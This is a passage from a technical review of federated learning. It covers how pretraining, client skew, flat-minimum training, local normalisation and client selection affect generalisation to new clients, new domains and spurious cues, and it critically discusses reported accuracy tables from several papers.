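In the theory of Jhunjhunwala and colleagues, skew harms only filters that start with the wrong sign. Pretraining aligns every filter with the pretraining signal, so it protects the filters on a new task if the new signal is similar enough. For example, if a filter's response to the old signal is 2 and the difference between the signals changes it by −0.5, the response is 1.5 and the filter is still aligned. A change of −3 would make the response −1, and the filter would be misaligned. In simulations with all filters aligned, neither the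 skew nor the number of local steps affected the test error.

Pretraining on unsuitable data should therefore help less, and some results support this. For chest X-rays at α = 0.3, Chen and colleagues obtained 68.9% from random weights, 69.1% from ImageNet weights and 74.8% from weights pretrained on fractals. *Scaling Synthetic-Image Pre-Training for Federated Fine-Tuning of Large Vision Models* (2026) cites the 74.8% result as a benefit of domain-relevant synthetic images, but fractals look no more like X-rays than photographs do, so similarity of subject cannot fully explain it. The pretraining loss may also matter, since the fractal network learned without labels and the ImageNet network learned to classify objects.

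*Initialization Is Critical* (2026), on forecasting electricity demand, concludes that pretrained weights help only if they are a suitable starting point for the later federated training. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review, says that weights pretrained on very different data could bias the global model, and that no known choice of starting weights guarantees convergence.

Even a very general model can become worse at new tasks after federated fine-tuning. *Decoupled Training with Local Reinforcement Fine-Tuning in Federated Learning* (2026) fine-tuned CLIP at α = 0.1 with eight labelled images per class, then tested it on classes that the clients had not trained on. The table gives average accuracy over its datasets, in per cent, for some of the methods:

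| Method | Clients' own data | All training classes | New classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 79.4 | 79.8 | 82.1 |
| PromptFL | 83.4 | 82.2 | 78.9 |
| FedMaPLe | 85.5 | 84.4 | 78.2 |
| pFedDC | 88.0 | 72.4 | 70.0 |
| FedDTL, the paper's own method | 90.6 | 89.7 | 82.3 |

PromptFL, which averages the clients' prompts, improved accuracy on the training classes but lost 3.2 points on new ones. pFedDC, a personalised method, gained 8.6 points on the clients' own data but lost 12.1 on new classes. The losses were largest on satellite images of land use, where FedMaPLe scored 30.6% on new classes, compared with CLIP's 55.8%. Only FedDTL kept CLIP's average accuracy on new classes, and it scored higher than CLIP on the satellite images, at 63.9%. Tuning on a few classes could also reduce accuracy on others when clients are IID, so skew may not account for all of these losses.

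PromptFL never changes the network that computes image features, so its lower accuracy on new classes must come from the averaged prompt, which describes those classes less well than CLIP's original text did. This resembles the misaligned head in ordinary FedAvg. In both cases, lower accuracy on a new task does not prove that the backbone's features have become worse. A new linear head trained on PromptFL's frozen image network would be as accurate after federated prompt learning as before it. With LoRA or full fine-tuning it might not be, because both can change the image features.

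## Clients and domains not seen in training

A federated model often has to do the task it was trained on for people or institutions that contributed no data, whereas a transfer test changes the task. Many phones that use a shared keyboard model may never take part in training it, and a hospital may adopt a model that other hospitals trained.

### New examples and new clients

A model can do worse on a new client than on its training data for two reasons: the examples are new, and the client's distribution may be new as well. Yuan and colleagues separate the two effects by comparing three average losses. $F_{\text{train}}$ is the loss on the participating clients' training examples, $F_{\text{val}}$ is the expected loss on new examples from the same clients, and $F_{\text{new}}$ is the expected loss on clients that did not take part. Then

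$$F_{\text{new}}-F_{\text{train}}=\underbrace{(F_{\text{val}}-F_{\text{train}})}_{\text{out-of-sample gap}}+\underbrace{(F_{\text{new}}-F_{\text{val}})}_{\text{participation gap}}.$$

An experiment that holds out only clients measures the sum of the out-of-sample gap and the participation gap, while one that holds out only examples measures just the out-of-sample gap. Yuan and colleagues held out both on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, first 20% of the clients and then 20% of each remaining client's data. If all clients have the same distribution, the participation gap is zero for any model, even one that overfits badly.

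They trained models on six tasks. In EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, each client is a writer. The Shakespeare clients are speaking roles, the Stack Overflow clients are users of the forum, and the CIFAR clients are artificial. The table gives accuracy in per cent after federated training. The last column gives the participation gap of a model trained on the same clients' pooled data.

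| Task | Training examples | New examples, same clients | New clients | Participation gap | Gap with pooled training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST, digits | 100.0 | 99.6 | 98.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| EMNIST, digits and letters | 91.8 | 86.3 | 85.4 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 97.5 | 83.3 | 81.6 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.8 | 57.2 | 54.2 | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| Shakespeare, next character | 58.8 | 56.5 | 56.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
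| Stack Overflow, next word | 26.4 | 25.5 | 25.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The participation gaps are small, and on most tasks the out-of-sample gap is much larger (42.6 points on CIFAR-100). Still, the error rate on digits rises from 0.4% for participating writers to 1.1% for new ones. Training on the participants' pooled data leaves participation gaps of about the same size, so they come from differences between clients and not from federated averaging.

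Average accuracy also doesn't show how poorly the worst clients do. On digits, 5th-percentile accuracy was 100% for writers who took part in training and 91.7% for new writers. Yuan and colleagues report that new clients tend to have a longer tail of low accuracies, but CIFAR-100 is an exception, where the gap between participating and new clients was 3.0 points at the 95th percentile and only 0.5 at the 5th.

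Recruiting more clients improves accuracy even if the total amount of data stays the same. In one experiment on handwritten digits, the training set ranged from 128 examples from each of 5% of the writers to 8 examples from each of 80% of them. Accuracy was higher with more writers, both on new writers and on new examples from the writers used in training.

### Why a label split hides the participation gap

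Yuan and colleagues also divided the EMNIST digits among artificial clients, using the Dirichlet method of Hsu and colleagues. These clients differed more in their class proportions than the real writers did, yet the participation gap almost disappeared. The gap was also minimal when the researchers split CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 by label.

A short calculation shows why. Under a label split, images of a class have the same distribution on every client, so the global model's expected loss on class $c$, written $L_c$, is the same for new clients as for participants. Only the class proportions can differ. If $\pi_c$ is the share of class $c$ in the whole population and $\bar q_c$ is its average share among the participants, then

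$$F_{\text{new}}-F_{\text{val}}=\sum_c(\pi_c-\bar q_c)\,L_c.$$

Suppose cats and dogs each make up 10% of the population, but 12% and 8% of the participants' data. If the model misclassifies 30% of cats and 20% of dogs, the participation gap in error is −0.02 × 30 + 0.02 × 20 = −0.2 percentage points, so the model is slightly more accurate on new clients than on participants. The differences in class shares between participants and the population shrink quickly as more clients join. With ten classes and α = 0.1, the standard deviation of a class's share is 0.21 for a single client, but only about 0.02 for the average over 80 independent clients.

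With real writers, $L_c$ itself changes, because a new writer's sevens may look unlike any in the training data. Yuan and colleagues attribute the difference to how much of the population each client covers. A client in a label split draws from the full variety of each of its classes, whereas a writer supplies only one style. They estimated an average entropy, a measure of variety, of about 48 nats for label-split clients and 44 for real writers, so it takes more writers to represent the population.

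Dirichlet experiments measure how label skew affects learning from a fixed collection of images, usually by testing on images from that same collection. They provide little evidence about new clients whose images look different. Holding out some of the Dirichlet clients does not solve this, because their images come from the same collection and almost any method would appear to generalise well to them.

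For datasets without real clients, Yuan and colleagues propose a semantic split. Like Arisdakessian and colleagues, they cluster images by their embeddings, but they cluster each class separately so that the clusters cannot simply reproduce the labels. They then match similar clusters from different classes and give each matched set to one client, which might receive light, thin sevens together with light, thin fours. The CIFAR clients in the table come from this procedure, which restored the participation gap. These gaps depend on the embedding network and the clustering, so they are weaker evidence about real populations than the gaps for writers and forum users.

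### Bounds from what the model reveals

Wang, Long and Mao (2025), in *Generalization in Federated Learning*, derive limits on both gaps from information theory. Imagine drawing two clients from the population for each of $K$ places in training and tossing a coin $V_i$ to decide which of them takes part. If the trained model $W$ contains no information about the coin, it cannot favour the participant over the other client. For losses between 0 and 1, the participation gap is at most

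$$\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\mathbb E\sqrt{2\,I(W;V_i)},$$

where $I$ measures how much $W$ reveals about the coin to someone who knows both clients' data. A similar term, with a coin for each training example, limits the out-of-sample gap. A fair coin carries at most 0.69 nats of information, and at that value the bound is 1.18, which rules nothing out.

Differential privacy limits how much a change in the training data can affect the model, so it also limits this information. With a privacy parameter of 1 for the whole training process, the participation term is at most $\sqrt{2/K}$, which is 0.14 for 100 clients and 0.014 for 10,000. The bound for 100 clients is far above the gaps in error rate in the six tasks, which were at most 0.05. A model with a small gap can still be poor, since one that ignores its training data contains no information about who participated and has no gap. The theory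 also assumes that new clients come from the same population as the participants, so it does not cover a hospital with a new kind of scanner.

### Flat minima

Under larger input shifts, a model needs to tolerate some mismatch between training and test data. One proposal is to look for weights around which the loss stays low. If the loss rises steeply on all sides, a slight difference between the training and test loss functions can leave the trained weights where the test loss is high. *Improving Generalization in Federated Learning by Seeking Flat Minima* (Caldarola, Caputo and Ciccone, 2022) measures the steepness by the largest eigenvalue $\lambda$ of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. Moving a distance $\delta$ from a minimum in the steepest direction raises the loss by about $\tfrac12\lambda\delta^2$.

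In one experiment, CIFAR-100 was divided among 100 clients. When each client had images from only one class (α = 0), the global model trained with FedAvg had a largest Hessian eigenvalue, λ, of 93.5. A combination of methods designed to find flat minima reduced λ to 24.6. At that value, moving the weights by 0.1 in the direction of greatest curvature would raise the loss by about 0.12 instead of 0.47.

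The combination changes both the local training and the server. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) replaces the client's loss $L(\theta)$ with the highest loss within a distance ρ of the current weights:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho}L(\theta+\epsilon).$$

At each step, the client moves its weights a distance ρ in the direction that increases the loss, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. An adaptive version, ASAM, adjusts the neighbourhood to the scale of the weights, because rescaling a network's weights can change its apparent sharpness without changing its predictions. During the last quarter of training, the server keeps a running average of global models from different rounds, a method called stochastic weight averaging (SWA).

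The table shows accuracy on ordinary test images, in per cent, with five clients per round. The experiment uses the same split as Hsu and colleagues. If α is also defined as in their work, α = 0.5 on CIFAR-100 means only about 1.5 effective classes per client.

| Method | CIFAR-100, α = 0 | CIFAR-100, α = 0.5 | CIFAR-100, α = 1000 | CIFAR-10, α = 0 | CIFAR-10, α = 0.05 | CIFAR-10, α = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
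| FedAvg | 30.3 | 40.4 | 49.9 | 65.0 | 69.2 | 84.5 |
| With SAM | 31.0 | 44.7 | 54.0 | 70.2 | 73.5 | 84.6 |
| With ASAM | 36.0 | 45.6 | 54.8 | 73.7 | 75.6 | 84.8 |
| With SWA | 39.3 | 43.9 | 51.0 | 69.7 | 73.5 | 84.4 |
| With ASAM and SWA | 42.0 | 49.2 | 53.9 | 76.4 | 76.1 | 84.9 |

ASAM and SWA together raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 by nearly 12 points under the strongest skew and 4 under the weakest. On CIFAR-10 the gains were 11.4 and 0.4 points. Flat-minimum training helps when clients differ, but flatness may not be the reason. SAM lowered the largest eigenvalue from 93.5 to 70.3 but added less than a point of accuracy, while SWA added 9 points even though it raised the largest eigenvalue. Caldarola and colleagues point out that SWA lowered the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the fifth largest, another common measure of sharpness. But FedAvg's minima were sharp at every level of skew,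 so sharpness alone cannot explain why accuracy falls as skew increases.

Fluctuation between rounds is a simpler explanation for much of the gain. With five single-class clients per round, averaging over rounds probably helps by bringing in classes missing from the current round, as server momentum did in the experiments of Hsu and colleagues. With 20 clients per round, the gain from ASAM and SWA on CIFAR-100 at α = 0 shrank from 11.8 to 3.0 points. Caldarola and colleagues also found that FedAvg could largely catch up under strong skew when trained for about ten times as many rounds.

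To test robustness to shifted inputs, they evaluated the same models on CIFAR test images altered by 19 types of corruption, including noise, blur, fog and snow, each at five levels of severity. At the highest severity, ASAM, with or without SWA, gave the best results across the values of α. These models were usually more accurate on clean images too, so part of their advantage may reflect generally better training. Comparing the drop in accuracy from clean to corrupted images would show whether they are also less sensitive to corruption.

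A test on landmark photographs better represents real new clients, because the 1,262 training clients were photographers and the test images came from other photographers. ASAM with SWA raised accuracy from FedAvg's 61.9% to 68.3%, while training on the pooled photographs reached 74.0%. The experiment had no test on new photographs by the participants, so whether the participation gap shrank is unknown.

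### Normalisation fitted to each client

Another approach removes some of the differences in appearance before they reach the later layers. Batch normalisation rescales each channel's output $z$ to

$$\gamma\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta,$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that output over the data, and γ and β are learned. Suppose a channel responds to brightness, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20 at hospital A, and a mean of 150 and a standard deviation of 40 at hospital B. A value one standard deviation above the local mean is 120 at A and 190 at B, and local normalisation turns both into 1. If the hospitals average their statistics to 125 and 30, the same two values become −0.2 and 2.2. The later layers then receive different inputs for what may be the same tissue.

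FedBN, the method of Li and colleagues, keeps all four normalisation values on the client and averages only the other weights. They tested it on digits in five styles, on objects photographed in four settings (Office-Caltech), on six styles of picture (DomainNet), and on brain scans from four institutions for diagnosing autism (ABIDE). Each client held one style, setting or institution. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the clients:

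| Dataset | Each client alone | FedAvg | FedBN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 82.6 | 82.7 | 85.2 |
| Office-Caltech | 65.1 | 62.7 | 70.5 |
| DomainNet | 42.8 | 41.5 | 48.0 |
| ABIDE | 63.3 | 67.8 | 68.7 |

FedAvg did worse than training alone on two of the four datasets, Office-Caltech and DomainNet, even though each client had only 62 and 105 images respectively. The largest loss was on DomainNet's quick line drawings, where accuracy fell from 73.1% with training alone to 56.1% with FedAvg. FedBN recovered most of this loss, reaching 71.3%. Feature skew can therefore cancel the benefit of extra data, and normalising locally restores much of that benefit.

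All these tests use clients that took part in training. A new client has no normalisation values, which the network needs. If the client can join the training, it learns its own. Otherwise, Li and colleagues give it the average γ and β of the existing clients and compute μ and σ from its own unlabelled images. They tested this on two altered versions of MNIST, one of the digit collections used in training. FedBN's accuracy was 92.5% on digits with thinner or thicker strokes and 94.6% on digits with swellings and fractures, compared with 91.3% and 93.6% for FedAvg.

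The method beats FedAvg by only about one point, on digits that differ from a training style in fairly simple ways. It also needs a batch of images from the new client, so it cannot handle the first patient at a new clinic. Label skew could also cause errors. If a clinic's first hundred images all show one disease, their mean reflects the disease as well as the scanner, and subtracting it may remove information that the classifier needs.

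### Holding out a whole domain

Domain generalisation is a stricter test. Researchers train a model on some domains, such as photographs and paintings or data from different hospitals, and test it on a domain that no client had. The model may fail there because it lacks useful features or because it relies on cues that worked only in the training domains. Federated versions also vary how the domains are divided between clients. Each client may have a mixture of all the training domains or only one.

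In *Benchmarking Algorithms for Federated Domain Generalization* (2024), Bai, Bagchi and Inouye vary the number of clients and how strongly the training domains are separated across them. They conclude that large performance gaps remain, particularly with many clients, strong separation or more realistic datasets.

Caldarola and colleagues compared mixed and separated domains on IDDA, a set of computer-generated street scenes that vary in city, viewpoint and weather. Each client had 48 images, drawn either from all the training domains or from a single one. The held-out domain was the countryside in one experiment and rain in the other. The model labels every pixel as road, car, building and so on, and is scored out of 100 on how well its predicted regions overlap the true ones. SiloBN, a relative of FedBN, keeps the means and variances local but averages γ and β.

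| Method | Domains per client | Countryside held out: seen domains | Countryside | Rain held out: seen domains | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | Mixed | 63.3 | 48.6 | 65.2 | 27.4 |
| ASAM and SWA | Mixed | 60.8 | 44.2 | 63.2 | 51.8 |
| FedAvg | One | 42.1 | 36.0 | 39.5 | 24.6 |
| ASAM and SWA | One | 45.2 | 39.7 | 42.1 | 45.4 |
| SiloBN | One | 45.9 | 32.8 | 48.1 | 39.7 |

Separating the domains across clients lowered FedAvg's score by 21 to 26 points on domains it had trained on. On the held-out domains, the score fell by 13 points in the countryside and 3 in the rain. The loss in the rain was small because FedAvg already did badly there when each client's data mixed the domains. Strong separation therefore harms the model on domains it has trained on at least as much as on new ones. Reporting results only for held-out domains could miss most of the loss.

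The gain from a specialised method depends on the held-out domain. With separated clients, ASAM and SWA added 21 points in the rain and 4 in the countryside. With mixed clients, they added 24 in the rain but lowered the score by 4 in the countryside. SiloBN also helped in the rain but did worse than FedAvg in the countryside. Rain mostly changes a scene's appearance, whereas the countryside changes its content, and correcting image statistics cannot teach a model about unfamiliar surroundings. With mixed clients, SWA alone raised FedAvg's score in the rain from 27.4 to 47.7, so most of the improvement there required no change to local training.

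Caldarola and colleagues also used Cityscapes, a dataset of real street scenes, and tested on cities absent from every client's data. FedAvg scored 43.6 when each client had images from a mixture of cities and 38.7 when each had images from only one. ASAM raised these scores to 45.9 and 42.3. These gains of 2.3 and 3.6 points are much smaller than those in simulated rain, and are probably a better guide to what such methods achieve on real images.

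Some work on domain shift tests only on domains seen in training. *Joint Domain-Class Modeling for Federated Learning Under Feature Skew* (Najafi, Tavassolipour and Shariatpanahi, 2026) uses PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Each client has one style, but the test set contains all four. The server groups clients whose early weight updates are similar, without knowing their true styles. It then gives the model's classification head a separate output for each pair of group and class, such as "dog, group 2". A prediction counts as correct if the class is right, even if the group is wrong.

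This raised FedAvg's accuracy by 0.7 to 2.6 points on PACS and by 3.4 to 3.9 on Office-Caltech. These figures are each run's highest test accuracy, so they make all the methods look somewhat better than they would in use. With FedAvg, assigning each image to a random group during training gave larger gains than using the inferred groups. The extra outputs therefore seem to help mainly by regularising the head, not by representing domains. Every test style also appeared in training, so the results concern feature skew among participants and do not show how the model would handle a fifth style.

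### Skin images from six centres

Hospital data combine all these difficulties, as the skin-lesion dataset from *FLamby* illustrates. *Federated Transfer Learning for Medical Image Classification under Mixed Skew* (Leclercq, Bougleux and colleagues, 2026) uses its six centres for training, which have between 437 and 12,413 images each. (*FLamby* gives 225 for one centre, which is probably a misprint.) At the second-largest centre, 94% of the images belong to one of the eight classes, and the fifth-largest has only three classes. The images also look different from centre to centre.

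All the methods started from a network pretrained on ImageNet. The scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the per-class accuracies, so a model cannot score well by always predicting its centre's most common class. Leclercq and colleagues tested each centre's own model after local training rather than the averaged global model. PAFP-alt gives the more even results of their two main methods.

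| Centre | Images | Trained alone | FedAvg | PAFP-alt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,413 | 80.2 | 80.0 | 76.5 |
| 2 | 3,954 | 75.5 | 55.9 | 71.9 |
| 3 | 3,359 | 70.7 | 67.1 | 64.4 |
| 4 | 2,258 | 70.2 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| 5 | 814 | 64.2 | 23.6 | 63.6 |
| 6 | 437 | 35.7 | 55.6 | 62.6 |
| Average of centres | | 66.1 | 56.6 | 67.5 |

FedAvg helped only the smallest centre, which gained 20 points. The largest centre scored about the same as it did alone, and the other four did worse, with the biggest drop, 41 points, at the fifth centre. A large centre has little reason to join such a federation to improve its own accuracy, although its data may help the smallest centre.

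PAFP-alt adds a small alignment module before each part of the network that the centres fine-tune. Each centre keeps its modules private and trains them to bring the means and variances of its features close to an average that the server computes. This uses the same idea as FedBN, with a common target for the aligned features. The centres alternate between training these modules and the shared weights, so that the alignment does not distort the shared weights.

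PAFP-alt's average is 11 points above FedAvg's, but alignment accounts for only part of that gain. Fine-tuning only the last two blocks of the network, without alignment modules, raised the average to 62.3, so about half the gain came from leaving most of the pretrained network unchanged. PAFP-alt also has a higher average than centres training alone, but only because of the smallest centre. Across the other five, PAFP-alt averages 68.5 and training alone averages 72.1.

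Leclercq and colleagues tested only centres that took part in training, so their results cover feature and label skew among participants, not domain generalisation. A seventh centre would have no alignment modules. It could perhaps fit new ones to the server's target statistics without labels, much as a new FedBN client computes its own means and variances. However, its mix of diseases would again affect its own statistics. The earlier street-scene results are also a reason for caution, because methods that improved performance in familiar domains did not always improve it in a new one.

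### Shifted inputs and unknown classes

In all these experiments, the correct answer for every test image was a class seen in training, even when the image was blurred or taken in the rain. A deployed model also receives inputs that belong to no known class, such as images of a skin disease absent from every centre's training data. Researchers call both kinds of input out-of-distribution, but the model should classify the first kind and reject the second.

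An ordinary classifier cannot reject an input, because its probabilities always add up to one over the known classes. If a model for cats and dogs gives a photograph of a truck a cat score of 4 and a dog score of 1, it reports a 95% probability of a cat. Detecting the truck requires a separate measure of how unusual the input is and a threshold above which the model rejects the input. Lowering the threshold catches more unknown objects but also rejects more ordinary images. Accuracy on corrupted images or new domains does not measure how well a model detects unknown classes.

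Classifying images from new domains can conflict with detecting unknown objects. A network that ignores unusual appearance so that it can classify a road in the rain may also miss the signs of an unknown object. Label skew adds a difficulty specific to federated learning. If a client has only images of cats and dogs, a detector fitted to its data would reject deer as well as objects that appear in no client's data. The detector should accept deer if the global model has learned to recognise them from another client's data.

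The federated methods FOOGD and FedSDWC both classify inputs under distribution shift and detect unknown inputs. FOOGD estimates the probability density of each client's data and combines the estimates into a global one. Inputs in regions of low density are likely to be unknown. The global estimate also guides training toward features that remain stable when the appearance of a known class changes. FedSDWC models how features that stay the same across domains interact with those that vary, and uses the resulting representation for both tasks.

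## When differences between clients expose misleading cues

A model can learn the right features and still fail in a new domain because it also relies on cues that worked only in its training data. Suppose a network has to tell cows from camels. In client A's photographs, most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand, so the background predicts the label almost as well as the animal does. Client B's photographs come from a dry farm and a green zoo, so its cows mostly stand on sand and its camels on grass. The link between background and label is a spurious correlation, meaning that it holds in some data but has nothing to do with what makes an animal a cow.

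A model does not necessarily use a spurious correlation in its training data. The review *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) reserves the term "shortcut learning" for models that rely on such a correlation and fail when it disappears or reverses.

Differences between clients can make this problem worse or better. Local training rewards A's model for treating grass as a sign of a cow and B's model for the opposite, so each model fails on the other client's photographs. But comparing the two clients' data would show that the animal predicts the label in the same way on both, while the background does not. Neither client can make that comparison alone, and the server receives only their model weights.

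### When opposing biases cancel

Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Every Client Is an Environment*, use a simple model to show when averaging removes a spurious cue. Client $k$ has a stable cue and a spurious cue $s_k$, which depends on the target $y$:

$$s_k=c_k\,y+\xi,\qquad c_k=\bar c+\delta r_k.$$

Here ξ is random noise, $\bar c$ is the bias all clients share, and δ is the size of each client's own bias. The sign $r_k$ is +1 for half of the clients and −1 for the rest, so the signs sum to zero.

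For a small example, suppose that each of four clients learns a weight of 1 for the stable cue and $c_k$ for the spurious one, and the server averages them equally. Liu and colleagues measure "leakage", the size of the spurious weight divided by the length of the whole weight vector:

| $\bar c$ | δ | Spurious weights of the four clients | Averaged weights (stable, spurious) | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
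| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75, 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 | 1, 0.25 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0.5 | 0.45 |

In the top row, every client relies on the spurious cue, but the averaged model does not. Raising δ to 1.5 would make each client's own model much worse and leave the average unchanged. In the bottom row, the clients all rely on the cue in the same way, so averaging preserves all of the bias, and adding more clients of the same kind would not remove it.

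Spurious weights do not always cancel when equal numbers of clients have each sign. FedAvg weights clients by dataset size, so if the clients in the top row held 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the data, the averaged spurious weight would be 0.2. If the server instead picked two of the four at random each round, both would have the same sign a third of the time.

Liu and colleagues tested the model with 30 simulated clients, adding an artificial spurious variable to real traffic speeds from Los Angeles. Leakage rose roughly in proportion to $\bar c$ when δ was 0.5. When $\bar c$ was zero, leakage stayed near zero as δ rose from 0.3 to 1.5, while clients that trained alone relied more and more on the spurious variable.

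This result comes from forecasting, not image recognition, and from the paper's own method, ATLAS. Each ATLAS client keeps its own network and sends the server only a codebook, a small set of vectors meant to represent conditions such as rush hour or bad weather. In the cancellation experiment, the codebook was a single vector of two numbers. The paper also proves that the error in the averaged codebook is the weighted average of the clients' deviations from the ideal codebook. But this follows almost directly from the definition of a deviation, and it does not show that real clients' deviations cancel.

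Averaging whole networks worked badly in ATLAS. On the Los Angeles data, the mean absolute error was 3.3 when clients shared only the codebook, 5.9 when they shared nothing and 11.9 when they shared everything. But plain FedAvg with the same type of network had an error of 3.9, so averaging the weights cannot by itself explain the high error.

In an image classifier, opposing biases might cancel in the head but not in the backbone. Collins and colleagues proved for a linear model that several local steps strengthen features that clients use with opposite signs. FedAvg's backbone could therefore still respond to grass even though the averaged head does not use that response, and a new head trained on client A's photographs could start using it again.

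### Choosing clients with different biases

When clients' biases do not balance, the server can change the average by choosing which clients train. FedDiverse, the method of Németh, Fanì and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Driven Learning*, scores each client's data in three ways. With $Y$ for the class and $A$ for an attribute such as the background, the scores for class imbalance, attribute imbalance and spurious correlation are

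$$\Delta_{CI}=1-\frac{H(Y)}{\log|\mathcal Y|},\qquad \Delta_{AI}=1-\frac{H(A)}{\log|\mathcal A|},\qquad \Delta_{SC}=\frac{2\,I(Y;A)}{H(Y)+H(A)}.$$

$H$ is entropy, $|\mathcal Y|$ and $|\mathcal A|$ are the numbers of classes and attributes, and $I(Y;A)$ is the mutual information, which is zero when the background reveals nothing about the class. All three scores run from 0 to 1. Four clients with 100 photographs each might look like this:

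| Client | Cows on grass | Cows on sand | Camels on grass | Camels on sand | Class imbalance | Attribute imbalance | Spurious correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 | 0 | 0 | 0.53 |
| B | 5 | 45 | 45 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.53 |
| C | 45 | 45 | 5 | 5 | 0.53 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 45 | 5 | 45 | 5 | 0 | 0.53 | 0 |

Clients A and B have identical scores although their biases are opposite, so FedDiverse cannot deliberately pair opposing clients. It can only mix clients like A and B with clients like C and D, where the background does not help predict the label.

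Clients usually have no background labels, so they must estimate the scores. After a short period of ordinary FedAvg, each client overfits a copy of the model with a loss that favours easy patterns. Images this copy classifies correctly probably follow the client's main correlation, and those it misclassifies are probably the exceptions. The client uses these two groups to train a classifier for the attribute, estimates the counts in the table and sends the server only the three scores. The method assumes that the attribute has exactly two values.

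The server then picks clients in sets of three. It draws the first with probability proportional to its spurious-correlation score, then adds the client whose mix of scores differs most from the first one's, and finally a client that is strong in the remaining dimension. It varies the order of the dimensions between sets.

Németh and colleagues measured accuracy on the worst group, meaning the combination of class and attribute that the model classifies least well. Waterbirds contains water birds and land birds on water and land backgrounds, and Spawrious contains dog breeds on beaches and snow. POW-D is an older method that selects the clients on which the global model has the highest loss. All the runs in the table use server momentum, and the accuracies are in per cent:

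| Dataset | Random selection | POW-D | FedDiverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 42.4 | 56.8 | 54.1 |
| Spawrious, two breeds, spurious correlation | 86.3 | 89.1 | 88.0 |
| Spawrious, four breeds, spurious correlation | 84.0 | 83.5 | 86.1 |
| Coloured digits, spurious correlation | 92.0 | 92.9 | 94.0 |
| Spawrious, 100 clients, class imbalance | 87.0 | 89.9 | 91.2 |

FedDiverse beat random selection on all seven datasets in the study, but on five of them the gain was only 1.4 to 2.3 points, and results often varied by one or two points between runs. POW-D, which does not estimate biases, did better than FedDiverse on two of the four datasets with a spurious correlation. However, it requires a loss value even from clients that end up not training.

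FedDiverse gains so much on Waterbirds because it selects the few unusual clients more often than random selection does. Of the 30 clients, 25 had mostly the same spurious correlation as the whole dataset, three had mainly class imbalance and two had mainly attribute imbalance. A random selection of nine clients includes an average of 1.5 of those last five. FedDiverse's 54.1% is still little better than guessing between two classes. Giving the server the clients' true scores raised it to 58.9%, so estimation errors account for only part of the remaining problem.

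### Searching for cues that hold everywhere

Other methods try to make the model itself ignore cues that vary. An early federated example is FedIIR, which Guo, Guo and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Federated Learning via Implicit Invariant Relationships*. It assumes that some representation has the same relationship to the label on every client, including clients that never take part in training. To find it, each client adds a penalty to its usual loss:

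$$\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\big\|\nabla_\omega R_k-\nabla_\omega R\big\|^2.$$

The penalty compares the gradient of client $k$'s loss $R_k$ with that of the average loss $R$, using only the weights ω of the head. Suppose a training step on client A would change the weights for the animal and the background by 1 and 0.5, and a step on client B would change them by 1 and −0.5. The average changes are 1 and 0, so each client's background change differs from the average by 0.5, and the penalty is positive. If both clients had A's bias, their gradients would be the same and the penalty would be zero. Like plain averaging, FedIIR therefore does not correct a bias that all clients share.

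Guo and colleagues also prove a bound for new clients whose data are a weighted combination of the participants' data, with some negative weights allowed. Suppose clients A and B have equal numbers of cows, with 80% of A's and 60% of B's standing on grass. Weights of 1.5 for A and −0.5 for B describe a new client with 90% on grass, and swapping the weights describes one with 50%. If both participants had 80%, every combination would also have 80%, so differences between participants widen the range of new clients that the bound covers. But the bound includes a term for how much the participants' inputs differ, so large differences also weaken its guarantee.

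The tests held out one domain at a time from four image collections. With one client per training domain, average accuracy on the held-out domains was 81.1% for FedIIR and 80.6% for FedAvg. With 50 clients, it was 77.0% and 71.3%. The domains were the same, so the larger gain with 50 clients probably comes more from faster training than from better detection of spurious cues. On three of the four collections, only three of the 50 clients trained in each round, so 100 rounds amounted to about six passes over the data instead of 100. Guo and colleagues did find that FedIIR improved faster than FedAvg, particularly in the first 50 rounds.

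*Federated Deconfounding and Debiasing Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduces FedDDL, which assumes more specifically that the misleading cue is the background and that software can separate it from the object. Each client uses a pretrained object detector to cut out the animal or vehicle, pastes it onto a blend of other backgrounds, and trains on both the original and the altered images. The clients also compute an average representation of the cut-out objects in each class, and a contrastive loss pulls every client's representations towards the resulting global averages.

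Qi and colleagues trained seven clients on photographs of animals and vehicles with seven backgrounds per class, and tested the global model on backgrounds that no client had. They repeated this with a different choice of training backgrounds. Accuracies are in per cent:

| Method | Animals, first split | Animals, second split | Vehicles, first split | Vehicles, second split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
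| FedAvg | 44.4 | 52.8 | 63.3 | 59.1 |
| FedIIR | 46.4 | 52.8 | 63.6 | 56.2 |
| FedDecorr | 48.1 | 53.1 | 67.4 | 61.3 |
| FedDDL | 53.4 | 62.6 | 73.4 | 66.2 |

FedDDL gained 7 to 10 points over FedAvg. FedIIR gained at most 2 and lost 3 on one split, and even FedDecorr, which only reduces correlations between features, did better than FedIIR. But FedDDL's detector gives it information that the other methods lack. On the second splits, changing the backgrounds alone produced at least half of FedDDL's gain, and a client can do that without comparing its data with other clients' data. Much of FedDDL's success therefore comes from making each client's data more varied rather than from using the differences between clients.

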